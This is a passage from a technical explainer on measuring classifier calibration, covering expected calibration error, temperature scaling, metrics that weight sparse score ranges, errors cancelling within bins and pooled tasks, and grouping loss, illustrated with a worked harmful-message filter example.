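The ECE is 0.104. Mean confidence is 0.716 and accuracy is 0.667, so the lower bound on the ECE is their difference, 0.049. The ECE is more than twice as high because one of the gaps is negative, and it partly cancels the positive gaps in that difference but not in the ECE, which uses absolute values.

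Top-label ECE can differ greatly from the original version even on a yes-or-no task. Suppose the filter answers "harmful" when its score is above 0.5 and "harmless" when it is below. The messages with the 9,000 lowest scores and the 100 highest then share a bin, because the filter's confidence in its answer is above 0.8 for all of them. The filter is slightly underconfident on the 9,000 and very overconfident on the 100, but mean confidence and accuracy in the bin are both 0.980, so the gap is zero. If the 250 messages in the middle bin all score almost exactly 0.5, the filter's top-label ECE is about 0.008, roughly a quarter of the 0.031 computed from its scores for "harmful". A reported ECE is therefore hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which probability it is based on.

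### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that most of their networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling removed most of it. The method divides the network's raw output for each class by a single number T before the outputs are turned into probabilities. T is the value that maximizes the likelihood of the correct answers on a separate set of labeled cases. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

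These are some of their results:

| Task | Network | Error rate | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles, 20 categories) | Deep averaging network | 20.1% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
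| Reuters (articles, 8 topics) | Deep averaging network | 3.0% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The 110-layer network was right 72.2% of the time. By the bound above, its mean confidence was within 16.5 points of that, so it was at most 88.7%. It was probably close to 88.7%, because the network was overconfident over most of the confidence scale.

Temperature scaling's single adjustable number was enough because much of the error was one-sided. According to Minderer and colleagues, a large part of miscalibration is typically average overconfidence or underconfidence, which temperature scaling corrects. More flexible methods did not do better. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 adjustable numbers on CIFAR-100, raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49% because it overfitted the small set of cases used to tune it.

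According to Lane, the 2017 paper started an intense interest in calibration metrics, and about ten new ones have appeared every year since. Pavlovic notes that ECE is still widely used, although its weaknesses are well known.

### Newer networks

Guo and colleagues found that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers and found no such general trend. Several of the most accurate families at the time, including the Vision Transformer, were better calibrated than older networks, and the most recent designs remained better calibrated after temperature scaling. Within most families, the larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated.

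The next generation was different again. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image models with three established ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. The Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. But the newer models were underconfident, unlike the networks of 2017. Temperature scaling again removed most of ConvNeXt's error, reducing its ECE to 0.016, and it reduced the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. (ECE values from these studies aren't directly comparable, because Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins and Hekler and colleagues used 15.)

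Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident matters most when the images change. Networks tend to become more confident relative to their accuracy on images unlike their training data. This makes an overconfident network worse calibrated, but it can bring an underconfident one closer to the diagonal. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set, Hekler and colleagues found that ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. It fell because the change in the images partly offset the newer models' existing underconfidence, not because they had become better at estimating their own accuracy.

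For the same reason, temperature scaling can make calibration worse. If T corrects a network's underconfidence on ordinary images, the network has less room to become more confident on difficult ones. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.034.

The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes modern networks as often better calibrated than older ones, citing Minderer and colleagues. The results for ConvNeXt show that this depends on which modern networks are considered. The survey also warns that correcting a network's probabilities on familiar data does not prevent confident errors on unfamiliar data.

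Better corrections than temperature scaling are now available. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on image classifiers and models for tabular data. With more than two classes, the best method overall was a version of matrix scaling with penalties that prevent overfitting. Without these penalties, matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling.

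Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score, and reported 15-bin ECE only as a diagnostic. Methods that sort scores into bins and replace each score with its bin's observed frequency did well on ECE, but on the tabular benchmarks they often made the Brier score worse.

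## How large deviations hide where few predictions fall

ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the cases, so it can stay low even when the calibration curve is far from the diagonal in bins with few cases. A bin with a smaller share can have a larger gap without raising ECE much.

### What a given ECE allows

Take any range of scores made up of whole bins, and let w be the share of cases in it. These bins contribute w times their average absolute gap to ECE. The other bins can't contribute less than zero, so

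average absolute gap in the range ≤ ECE / w

Even an ECE as low as 0.01 allows an average error of 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 on 2% of the cases if the other 98% are perfectly calibrated. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, derive a bound of the same form for cutoff calibration error, a measure described later in this section.

No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for any range whose share of the cases is smaller than the ECE. The filter's ECE is 0.031, and the 250 messages with scores above 0.6 are 2.5% of the total, so the ECE puts no limit on the gap in that range. Their mean score is 0.83, but only 95 of them, or 38%, are harmful. This gap of 0.45 adds only 0.025 × 0.45 ≈ 0.011 to the ECE.

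A much worse filter could have a lower ECE. Suppose none of the top 250 messages were harmful and the filter were perfectly calibrated on the other 9,750. Its ECE would be 0.025 × 0.83 ≈ 0.021, about a third lower than the real filter's. A filter whose scores were all 0.031 too low would have the same ECE as the real one, but about 86% of its top 250 messages would be harmful.

Requiring a lower ECE is not a practical solution. The ECE would have to be 0.0005 or less to guarantee an average gap of at most 0.05 among the top 1% of messages, but even a perfectly calibrated filter with these scores would typically have a measured ECE of about 0.003 on 10,000 messages, because of chance. The gap is much easier to detect by looking directly at the top 100 messages, where it is nine standard errors.

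The bound applies only to groups defined by their scores. For example, the scores for all messages in one language could be badly wrong while the ECE is zero, if the errors cancel out with those on messages in other languages.

### Rare events and very accurate models

When an event is rare, most predictions fall near 0. Calibrated scores must average to the base rate, which limits how many can be high. With a base rate of 3.3%, at most 0.033/0.6 = 5.5% of messages can have a score of 0.6 or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 3.3% even if every other score were 0. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, the limit would be 0.17%. Any well-calibrated filter therefore gives few high scores, and a badly calibrated one usually does too. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, give fraud detection and advertising as typical cases.

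Crowding can make the worse of two models look better. *Explain then Rank* (2024) compares two models that grade how relevant documents are to a search query. The one that concentrated its grades at the low end of the scale had the better ECE, although its predictions hardly covered the rest of the scale. A class-balanced version of ECE reversed the order, with 1.137 for the crowded model and 1.084 for the other. (Lower is better, and the errors can exceed 1 because these are grades and not probabilities.)

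The extreme case is a forecaster that always gives the base rate. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, included one among the 21 classifiers they ranked on tabular data. This forecaster had the best average rank, 3.16, on a measure closely related to ECE. On log-loss, which also rewards telling cases apart, only three of the other classifiers tended to do worse.

Very accurate models have the same problem at the other end of the scale, since most of their confidences are close to 1. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images. On 9,800 of them its confidence is 0.995 and it is right 99.5% of the time. On the other 200 its confidence is 0.80, but it is right on only 80 of them. Its ECE is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The classifier makes 169 mistakes in all, and 120 of them (71%) are among those 200 images, which get only 2% of the weight in ECE.

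The Reuters classifier that Guo and colleagues tested was right on 97.0% of articles and had an ECE of 0.85% before any correction. That ECE is compatible with an average gap of 0.43 between confidence and accuracy on 2% of the articles, though it isn't evidence that there was one.

High accuracy also caps the ECE of an overconfident model. If a model is right 99% of the time and always gives a confidence of 1, its ECE is only 0.01, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Lane describes an alternative for such cases called the soft F1 score. If a model's doubt is 1 minus its confidence, the score is twice the total doubt on wrong answers, divided by the sum of the total doubt and the number of mistakes. The best possible score is 1, and a model that is always certain but sometimes wrong scores 0. For the image classifier above, lowering the confidence on the 200 difficult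 images from 0.80 to the correct 0.40 would raise the score from 0.19 to 0.43, while the ECE would fall by only 0.008. But the score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

### Tenfold errors with small gaps

If a model predicts 0.001 for something that happens 1% of the time, its prediction is too low by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009. Even if the model made this error on every case, its ECE would be 0.009, which most people would consider very good. Matsubara and colleagues compare predicting 0.0001 for an event with a frequency of 0.01, which is a hundredfold error, with predicting 0.49 when the frequency is 0.50. The gap is slightly smaller in the first case. Small probabilities are common when events are rare and when a model has to divide its probability among many classes.

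Whether a relative error matters depends on how the prediction is used. A site that only acts on scores above 0.6 will treat 0.001 and 0.01 the same. But the difference matters to an advertiser who bids for ad space in proportion to the chance of a sale. If a sale is worth $100 and the prediction is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the advertiser will bid 10 cents for a space worth $1. Predicting 0.49 instead of 0.50 would only lower the bid from $50 to $49.

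Lane lists a simple relative measure, the expected-to-observed ratio, which is the number of events the probabilities imply divided by the number that occurred. For the filter it is 637.5/330 ≈ 1.9. The ratio is 2.2 for the 250 messages with scores above 0.6, and 1.3 for the 9,000 in the lowest bin. So scores in the lowest bin are a third too high, even though the bin's gap of 0.005 looked negligible. The ratio becomes unstable when very few events have occurred, and, like the mean prediction, it can look perfect when errors in different ranges offset each other.

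Matsubara and colleagues replace absolute gaps with test-based calibration error (TCE), the percentage of predictions that fail a statistical test of consistency with the outcomes in their bin. TCE puts rare and common events on the same scale from 0 to 100, but it measures the strength of the evidence for an error rather than the error's size. If every message had the mean score of its bin, the filter's TCE would be 100. The 9,000 predictions that are 0.005 too high would fail the test, just like the 100 that are 0.45 too high, because 9,000 messages are enough to detect an error that small.

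### Probabilities for the rare class

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, showed that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability that minority-class cases belong to that class, "despite ostensibly good overall calibration". They proposed averaging many models, each calibrated on a random sample in which both classes are equally common. They reported that this greatly improved the estimates for minority cases without much effect on overall calibration.

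Wallace and Dahabreh proposed the stratified Brier score to make such errors visible. It is the Brier score computed separately for cases where the event occurred and cases where it did not. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) illustrates the need for it with a model that gives every image a probability of 0. If one image in 100 shows the disease, the model's ordinary Brier score is 0.01, which looks very good. Its stratified scores are 1, the worst possible, for the diseased image and 0 for the healthy ones.

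The stratified score has a serious flaw as a measure of calibration, which the filter can illustrate. The table gives its scores as they are, and after replacing each one with the observed frequency in its bin. (Both columns treat every message as having the mean score of its bin.)

| | Original filter | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.031 | 0 |
| Brier score, all messages | 0.036 | 0.027 |
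| Brier score, harmful messages | 0.525 | 0.721 |
| Brier score, harmless messages | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The correction calibrates the filter and improves its overall Brier score, but the score for harmful messages gets much worse. The sum of the two stratified scores, which the chest X-ray paper suggests as a balanced measure, also gets worse, rising from 0.54 to 0.73.

This happens because calibration groups cases by their score, while the stratified score groups them by their outcome. After the correction, the harmful messages have an average score of only 0.17 because the filter can't distinguish most of them from harmless ones, and a calibrated filter must give the same score to messages it can't distinguish. Low probabilities for minority cases are therefore not evidence of miscalibration by themselves.

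*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) found this effect on real data. Methods that rebalance the classes had significantly lower Brier scores on the minority class, which the paper attributes to their overestimating that class's probabilities. The paper's proposed method had a higher minority-class score, but its calibration curve was close to the diagonal on 21 of 36 data sets. The paper advises caution with Brier scores stratified by class.

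Rebalancing also makes the probabilities less accurate overall. In *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026), three methods that train on rebalanced samples had Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.16, while two models fitted at the original base rate had about 0.035. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to scores and outcomes on separate data, recovered most of this loss. After it was applied to every method's output, one of the rebalancing methods was typically only 0.007 worse than the paper's own method.

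The stratified score does have one property that ECE lacks. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* generalises it to problems with many labels and proves when a score of this type is unaffected by the base rate. Let α be the average squared error on cases where the event occurred, β the average on cases where it did not, and π the base rate. Then

Brier score = πα + (1 − π)β

According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a measure built from these three quantities is unaffected by the base rate if and only if it depends on α and β alone. The proof assumes that the scores within each class keep the same distribution. The paper compares α and β to recall and specificity, the shares of harmful and harmless messages that a filter sorts correctly. Those shares also stay the same when harmful messages become more common. α and β are therefore useful for comparing a model's performance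 across sites with different base rates, but they can't establish whether the model is calibrated at any of them.

### Should errors count as often as they occur?

The best argument for ECE's weighting is that an error should count in proportion to how often it occurs. Errors at scores above 0.6 affect only one message in 40, because only that share of messages scores so high. Giving that range more weight would exaggerate a rare problem.

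Rossellini and colleagues support this with a theorem about decisions. Suppose a site blocks every message whose score is at least some threshold τ. Each wrongful block incurs a loss of τ and each harmful message left up incurs a loss of 1 − τ, so τ is the right threshold when the scores are calibrated. By the theorem, the average loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable with these scores by at most the population ECE.

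A score leads to a worse decision only if the threshold lies between the score and the true frequency. The expected loss from that decision is the distance between the threshold and the true frequency, so it can't be larger than the gap between the score and the true frequency. Averaging over all cases proves the result.

Not every calibration measure has this guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues adapt an example in which an event occurs in 75% of cases, and a model predicts, say, 0.74 whenever it will occur and 0.76 whenever it won't. Moving each prediction by 0.01 would make the model calibrated, so a measure called distance from calibration is at most 0.01. But anyone who acts on probabilities of 0.75 or more would act only when the event won't occur. The ECE is 0.385, which correctly reflects a serious problem.

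Now suppose that the site blocks every message with a score above 0.6. The scores imply that 17% of the blocks will be wrongful, or about 43 out of 250. In fact 155 are, or 62%. A threshold of 0.6 is appropriate if a wrongful block is 1.5 times as bad as a harmful message left up, so the costs are 0.6 and 0.4:

- With the filter, 155 wrongful blocks cost 93 and the 235 harmful messages left up cost 94, a total of 187.
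- Without it, all 330 harmful messages stay up and the total is 132.

The excess loss is 55/10,000 = 0.0055 per message, well below the ECE of 0.031, so the theorem holds. But at these costs the site would do better without the filter. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because harmful messages are rare. Leaving them all up gives a loss of only 0.0132 per message, so even a perfect filter couldn't save more than that. An ECE of 0.031 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is more than twice that maximum saving.

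Averaging over all messages also hides which people the errors affect. The 155 people whose harmless messages were blocked don't benefit from accurate scores on 9,000 messages that nobody was going to block.

The argument is weaker still if the mix of messages later changes. If the site starts using the filter on a forum where 20% of messages score above 0.6, an error that was rare during testing becomes common. The ECE rises from 0.031 to 0.106, even if the observed frequency at each score stays the same.

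The calibration curve moves when the base rate changes. Suppose that harmful messages become ten times as numerous, while the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Of the messages scoring above 0.6, 86% are now harmful and the mean score is 85%, so the scores in this range are almost exactly right. But the lowest scores are now far too low, because 13% of the messages scoring around 0.02 are harmful. The ECE quadruples to 0.124 even though the blocking decisions have become reliable. Matsubara and colleagues warn that when a calibration measure changes on a live system, it can be hard to tell whether the model has become worse or the base rate has moved.

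Weighting by cases is reasonable when losses add up over all cases, the same people bear them, and future cases resemble the test set. The ECE must also be small compared with the loss at stake. These conditions roughly hold for someone who uses a rain forecast every morning to decide whether to take an umbrella, since each mistake does about the same harm and a rarely used probability causes few mistakes. They don't hold for a site that automatically blocks its highest-scoring messages, because its blocking decisions all depend on a range of scores that contributes little to the ECE.

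### Measures that give sparse ranges more weight

Several measures keep absolute gaps but change how they combine them. This is what they give for the filter:

| Measure | Value | Weight on the 250 messages above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.031 | 2.5% |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.031 | 2.5% |
| Imbalanced calibration error | 0.21 | 29% |
| Region-balanced ECE | 0.27 | 40% |
| ECE above 0.6 only | 0.45 | 100% |

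Rossellini and colleagues propose **cutoff calibration error**. For each interval of scores, it averages label minus score over all messages, counting those outside the interval as zero. The error is the largest absolute value of this average over all intervals. Because the average still divides by the total number of cases, the error can never exceed ECE. For the filter, it equals ECE, since all the gaps have the same sign and the worst interval is the whole scale. Someone who reports only this number will therefore miss the problem with the top 250 messages. The interval from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.011, and dividing that by the interval's share of messages, 0.025, recovers the gap of 0.45.

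The advantage of cutoff calibration error is that it is possible to estimate it without assumptions about the shape of the curve, which is impossible for ECE. The general guarantee is weak for small samples, though. With 10,000 cases, it ensures with 95% probability only that the estimate is within 0.22 of the true value, and reducing this to 0.01 would take about 5 million cases. (Typical errors should be much smaller, as the guarantee covers the worst case.)

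The drawback is a weaker guarantee about decisions. Twice the cutoff error bounds the extra loss relative to the best rule that acts above some threshold, but not relative to rules that act only in the middle of the scale. Rossellini and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, because nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) lists another decision-based measure, Calibration Decision Loss. It covers a wider range of decisions but, like cutoff error, can't exceed ECE.

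**Imbalanced calibration error**, which Lane credits to Guilbert and colleagues, weights each bin by its share of the cases raised to a power α between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the Brier score.) When the classes are equally common, α is 1 and the result is ordinary ECE. As one class becomes very rare, α approaches 0 and all bins get nearly equal weight. The filter's base rate of 3.3% gives an α of about 0.21, which lowers the lowest bin's weight from 90% to 35% and raises the highest bin's from 1% to 14%.

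The measure's main weakness is that its weights depend on the balance of the classes rather than on how tightly the scores cluster. If half of all messages were harmful and almost every score was close to 0 or 1, the power would be 1 and a large error in the middle of the scale would remain hidden. The measure also can no longer be read simply as an average error per message, and its weights change with the base rate even if every gap stays the same.

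**Region-balanced ECE**, from Dawkins and Nejadgholi, is the unweighted average of the absolute gaps over all bins that hold a minimum number of cases. The minimum prevents bins with a handful of cases from dominating, but it can exclude the bins that matter most. With a minimum of 100 messages, all five of the filter's bins count and the result is 0.27, but with a minimum of 200, the two highest bins drop out and the result falls to 0.15. Like the unweighted sum of gaps, region-balanced ECE is less stable than ECE.

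**Error above a threshold** is ECE computed only on cases with scores above some value. Lane describes a version for problems with many classes that leaves out probabilities below 0.01, because large numbers of tiny probabilities would otherwise dominate the average. Another version uses the k highest-scoring cases. The result can depend heavily on k: for the filter, it is 0.45 for the top 250 messages, 0.26 for the top 1,000 and 0.13 for the top 2,000. Averaging over several values of k avoids having to choose one, but makes the result harder to interpret.

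For a site that blocks messages scoring above 0.6, the error above that threshold is the most useful number because it describes the messages the site blocks. The gap there is 0.45 with a standard error of 0.03, so 250 messages are enough to establish that the scores are much too high. However, 135 of the 330 harmful messages have scores below 0.2, and this measure excludes them. A site that also publishes low-scoring messages without review needs a separate figure for that range.

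## How opposite errors cancel within bins and across pooled tasks

The filter's worst errors show up in its calibration curve but not in its ECE. Both can miss errors, however, because each point on the curve is an average over a bin. If some scores in a bin are too high and others are too low, the errors offset each other and the point can land on the diagonal. The same thing can happen when an evaluator pools two tasks or two groups of people.

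### Inside a bin

The filter's lowest bin holds 9,000 messages with a mean score of 0.02, and 135 of them are harmful. The table doesn't show how the scores or the harmful messages are distributed within the bin. Suppose that 8,000 messages score 0.005 and the other 1,000 score 0.14, which gives the same mean, and that 1.5% of the messages are harmful at either score. The lower score is then 0.01 too low and the higher one is 0.125 too high. Weighted by each group's share of all messages, these errors add up to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0205, but they partly cancel within the bin, which contributes only 0.0045 to the ECE. Giving each score its own bin would raise the filter's ECE from 0.031 to 0.047.

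Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the hidden error can be very large. For any set of bins fixed in advance, they construct outcomes for which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. With the filter's five bins, the construction looks like this:

1. All the scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51, evenly spread, so they share one bin and their mean is 0.5.
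2. The event always happens when the score is below 0.5 and never happens when it is above 0.5.
3. The event therefore happens in half of the cases. This matches the mean score, so the bin's gap is 0.
4. At each individual score, though, the true frequency is either 1 or 0, so every score is wrong by about 0.5.

Ten equal-width bins would reveal this, because two of them meet at 0.5. But the same method can produce outcomes that ten bins fail to detect, if the event happens only in the lower part of each bin. Isotonic regression would also miss the problem, because it averages out any fall in frequency and would draw a flat line at 0.5.

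Real curves are usually smoother than this, which limits how much error can cancel within a bin. Kängsepp and colleagues showed that binning amounts to assuming the gap is constant inside each bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) bounds the error from this assumption. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of score, and no bin is wider than h, binning can change the ECE by at most L × h. The filter's gap grows by about 0.6 per unit over most of the scale and its bins are 0.2 wide, so the limit is about 0.12. This is four times the filter's ECE, so the bound isn't very useful with bins this wide.

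### Why binning never adds error

With unlimited data, binning can hide error but can't create it. Write g(s) for the gap at a single score s. A bin's gap is the average of g over the cases in the bin, and the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values:

|E[g(s) | s in bin]| ≤ E[|g(s)| | s in bin]

If we weight each bin by its share of the cases and sum over the bins, we get the binned ECE on the left and the population ECE on the right.

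This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that applying a convex (bowl-shaped) function to an average never gives more than averaging the function's values. Squaring is also convex, so the result holds for the L2 calibration distance as well, and Kumar and colleagues prove it for every power from 1 upward. The same argument shows that cutting existing bins into smaller ones can only bring the binned value closer to the truth or leave it unchanged. (This is about the population. On a finite sample, small bins also push the measured error upward.)

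Binning lowers the L2 distance whenever the gaps within a bin differ, but it lowers ECE only when some of those gaps have opposite signs. Suppose half of a bin's cases have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 0.3. The average absolute gap is 0.2 with or without binning, but binning lowers the root of the average squared gap from 0.224 to 0.2.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether binning hid calibration error in VGG16, an image classifier that was right on 64.3% of ImageNet photographs. They used 20,000 images to correct the model's confidence with Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose equal-mass bins, and 25,000 to measure the L2 distance for the model's top prediction. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins, a statistically significant difference. ECE also rose with the number of bins, whether the bins had equal mass or equal width. On CIFAR-10,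 where the model was right 93.1% of the time and they had only 8,000 images for measurement, the ECE results were inconclusive.

The size of the increase on ImageNet is uncertain because small-sample bias may account for part of it. The code in Kumar's *Uncertainty Calibration Library* (2019) uses up to 512 bins, with about 49 images per bin at that maximum, and it uses the ordinary estimate instead of the bias-corrected one that the paper recommends.

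### Two tasks with the same confidence

Finer bins don't stop errors from cancelling when the cases that offset each other have exactly the same score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from task A and 1,000 from task B, with a confidence of 0.8 every time. It is right on 95% of task A and 65% of task B, so its pooled accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence.

| | Task A | Task B | Pooled |
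|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right answers | 950 of 1,000 | 650 of 1,000 | 1,600 of 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gap | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| L2 calibration distance | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

On the pooled questions, the model looks perfectly calibrated because its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal, no matter how many bins the evaluator uses.

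It may seem that squaring the gaps should reveal the problem, since it makes −0.15 and 0.15 both positive. But pooling happens first. By the time anyone squares anything, the 2,000 questions have a single gap of 0, and its square is also 0. To find the error, the evaluator has to split the questions by task before computing the gaps. The L2 distance over the two tasks is then √(0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.15²) = 0.15, and averaging the two ECEs gives 0.15 as well. (There are several ways to combine scores from different tasks, and they don't always agree like this.)

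The inequality for bins also applies to tasks. At each score, the pooled gap is a weighted average of the tasks' gaps, so the population ECE of the pooled data can be lower than the average of the tasks' ECEs, weighted by number of cases, but not higher.

The pooled result also depends on the mix of questions. With 1,500 questions from task A and 500 from task B, the model would be right 87.5% of the time and its ECE would be 0.075. Someone who used the model only for task B would get 350 wrong answers per thousand, but the stated confidence implies 200.

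*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a language model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations, yet perfectly calibrated on the two together.

Errors in opposite directions occur in practice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to be overconfident on some tasks, such as logical reasoning, and that their overconfidence grew as questions became harder. On one set of easy questions, they were underconfident, reporting 80.5% confidence on average but answering 92.0% correctly. These averages don't show how much error a pooled ECE would miss, because errors on two tasks cancel only where the tasks' confidence ranges overlap, and models are usually less confident on harder questions.

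### Grouping loss

The two-task model has grouping loss, a term from a 2015 paper by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, which means it gives the same score to cases with different true probabilities. A model can be exactly calibrated at every score and still have high grouping loss, like the filter in the first section that gave 0.5 both to real threats and to lines quoted from films.

To define grouping loss, let S be a case's score and Y its outcome. Let Q be the true probability given everything known about the case, and let C be the average of Q over all cases with the same score. C is the height of the true calibration curve. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

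E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²]

The first part is the calibration loss, the square of the population L2 distance. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, averaged over all scores. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if every score equals the true probability.

If all the questions within a task are equally hard, the two-task model has a Brier score of 0.16. This is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.15² = 0.0225, and an irreducible loss of 0.1375.

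Calibration loss and grouping loss can each occur without the other. In the town from the first section, where it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration loss but a grouping loss of 0.25, because the true probability of rain is 1 on half the days and 0 on the rest. The forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones has a calibration loss of 0.0625 and no grouping loss.

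They also need different remedies. Replacing each score with its observed frequency removes calibration loss but, as with the forecaster who always says 50%, does not reduce grouping loss. If the two-task model gave 0.95 instead of 0.8, it would be right about task A but off by 0.30 on task B. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes grouping loss as the information lost when everything known about a case is reduced to a single score. It is zero only when the score alone determines the true probability.

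A correction for grouping loss must therefore use information besides the score. For the two-task model, the task is enough, because confidences of 0.95 on A and 0.65 on B would be exactly right. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) calibrated language models separately on each subgroup of questions and reported better Brier scores and less grouping loss.

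### How large is it in real models?

Nobody can compute grouping loss directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower bound. They sort the cases into bins by score and use half the data to train a decision tree, which divides each bin into regions based on the network's internal representation of each case. The tree is trained to find regions where the outcomes differ, and they measure the frequency in each region on the other half of the data. If a bin with a frequency of 0.7 divides into equal halves with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, its grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The loss may be larger, because true probabilities can also differ within a region.

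The estimate needs two corrections. With few cases per region, the frequencies differ partly by chance. Wide bins also mix cases that the model gave different scores, which inflates the grouping loss. Binning therefore makes calibration loss look smaller and grouping loss look larger.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues plot the results in a grouping diagram, a calibration curve with extra points in each bin that show the frequency in each of the bin's regions. The further apart those points are, the greater the grouping loss. Lane notes that the diagram is uncommon and requires the cases' features, so someone with only scores and labels can't draw it.

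Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. After isotonic regression, the ConvNeXt Tiny network had a calibration curve close to the diagonal, but it was strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. This split seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it showed. Results were similar on corrupted photographs, but the networks had little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

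They found the same pattern in BART, a language model they trained to recognize five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. It had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, both before and after recalibration. They found no evidence of grouping loss on the familiar topics, but there may have been some, since the method gives only a lower bound. Still, both experiments suggest that grouping loss is a bigger problem on unfamiliar data.

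Chen and colleagues made the first measurements on models that generate text. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were when they repeated the question. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and the French and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

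Yet the estimated grouping loss for Mistral's birth dates was only 0.0021, compared with a calibration loss of 0.0134. One reason may be that grouping loss, like ECE, is an average over cases, so a large error in a small group adds little to it. Chen and colleagues tested two models, both now old, with two ways of measuring confidence and three kinds of question. In all twelve combinations, the estimated grouping loss was at most a quarter of the calibration loss. For ConvNeXt on unusual images, however, grouping loss was larger than calibration loss.

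### Doesn't every imperfect model fail in some group?

Every imperfect model is miscalibrated on some group if the groups are fine enough. At the extreme, each group contains one case, and a single outcome can't match a predicted probability between 0 and 1. A badly calibrated group might therefore seem to show only that the model is imperfect.

The premise is correct, because a calibrated model with no grouping loss would give the true probability of every case, which is far more than anyone expects of a classifier. Perez-Lebel and colleagues accept that guarantees for individuals are impossible in general, and present subgroups as a compromise between individuals and the whole population. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because some groups are much better evidence of a problem than others.

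First, the group has to be large enough to distinguish its gap from chance. The accuracy on task B has a standard error of 0.015, so its gap of 0.15 is about ten standard errors. For a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy measured on 20 questions has a standard error of 0.09, so a gap of 0.15 could plausibly be due to chance. An evaluator who searches many small groups will find large gaps in some by luck, which is why Perez-Lebel and colleagues choose their regions on one half of the data and measure the gaps on the other.

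Very fine groups are also a poor basis for correcting a model. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with a decision tree that predicts the observed frequency in each of its groups. With all cases in one group, its calibration loss is 0 and its grouping loss is 0.15. In a more finely divided tree, grouping loss falls to 0.12 but calibration loss rises to 0.29, because each prediction is estimated from very few cases.

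The group must also be identifiable before the outcome is known. We can tell in advance which task a question belongs to, but not whether a message is harmful. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, reports a pooled ECE of 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. This split shows that the model is confident when it wrongly flags harmless items. But it isn't a fair test of calibration because, like the stratified Brier score, it groups cases by their outcome, and even a perfectly calibrated model can fail it.

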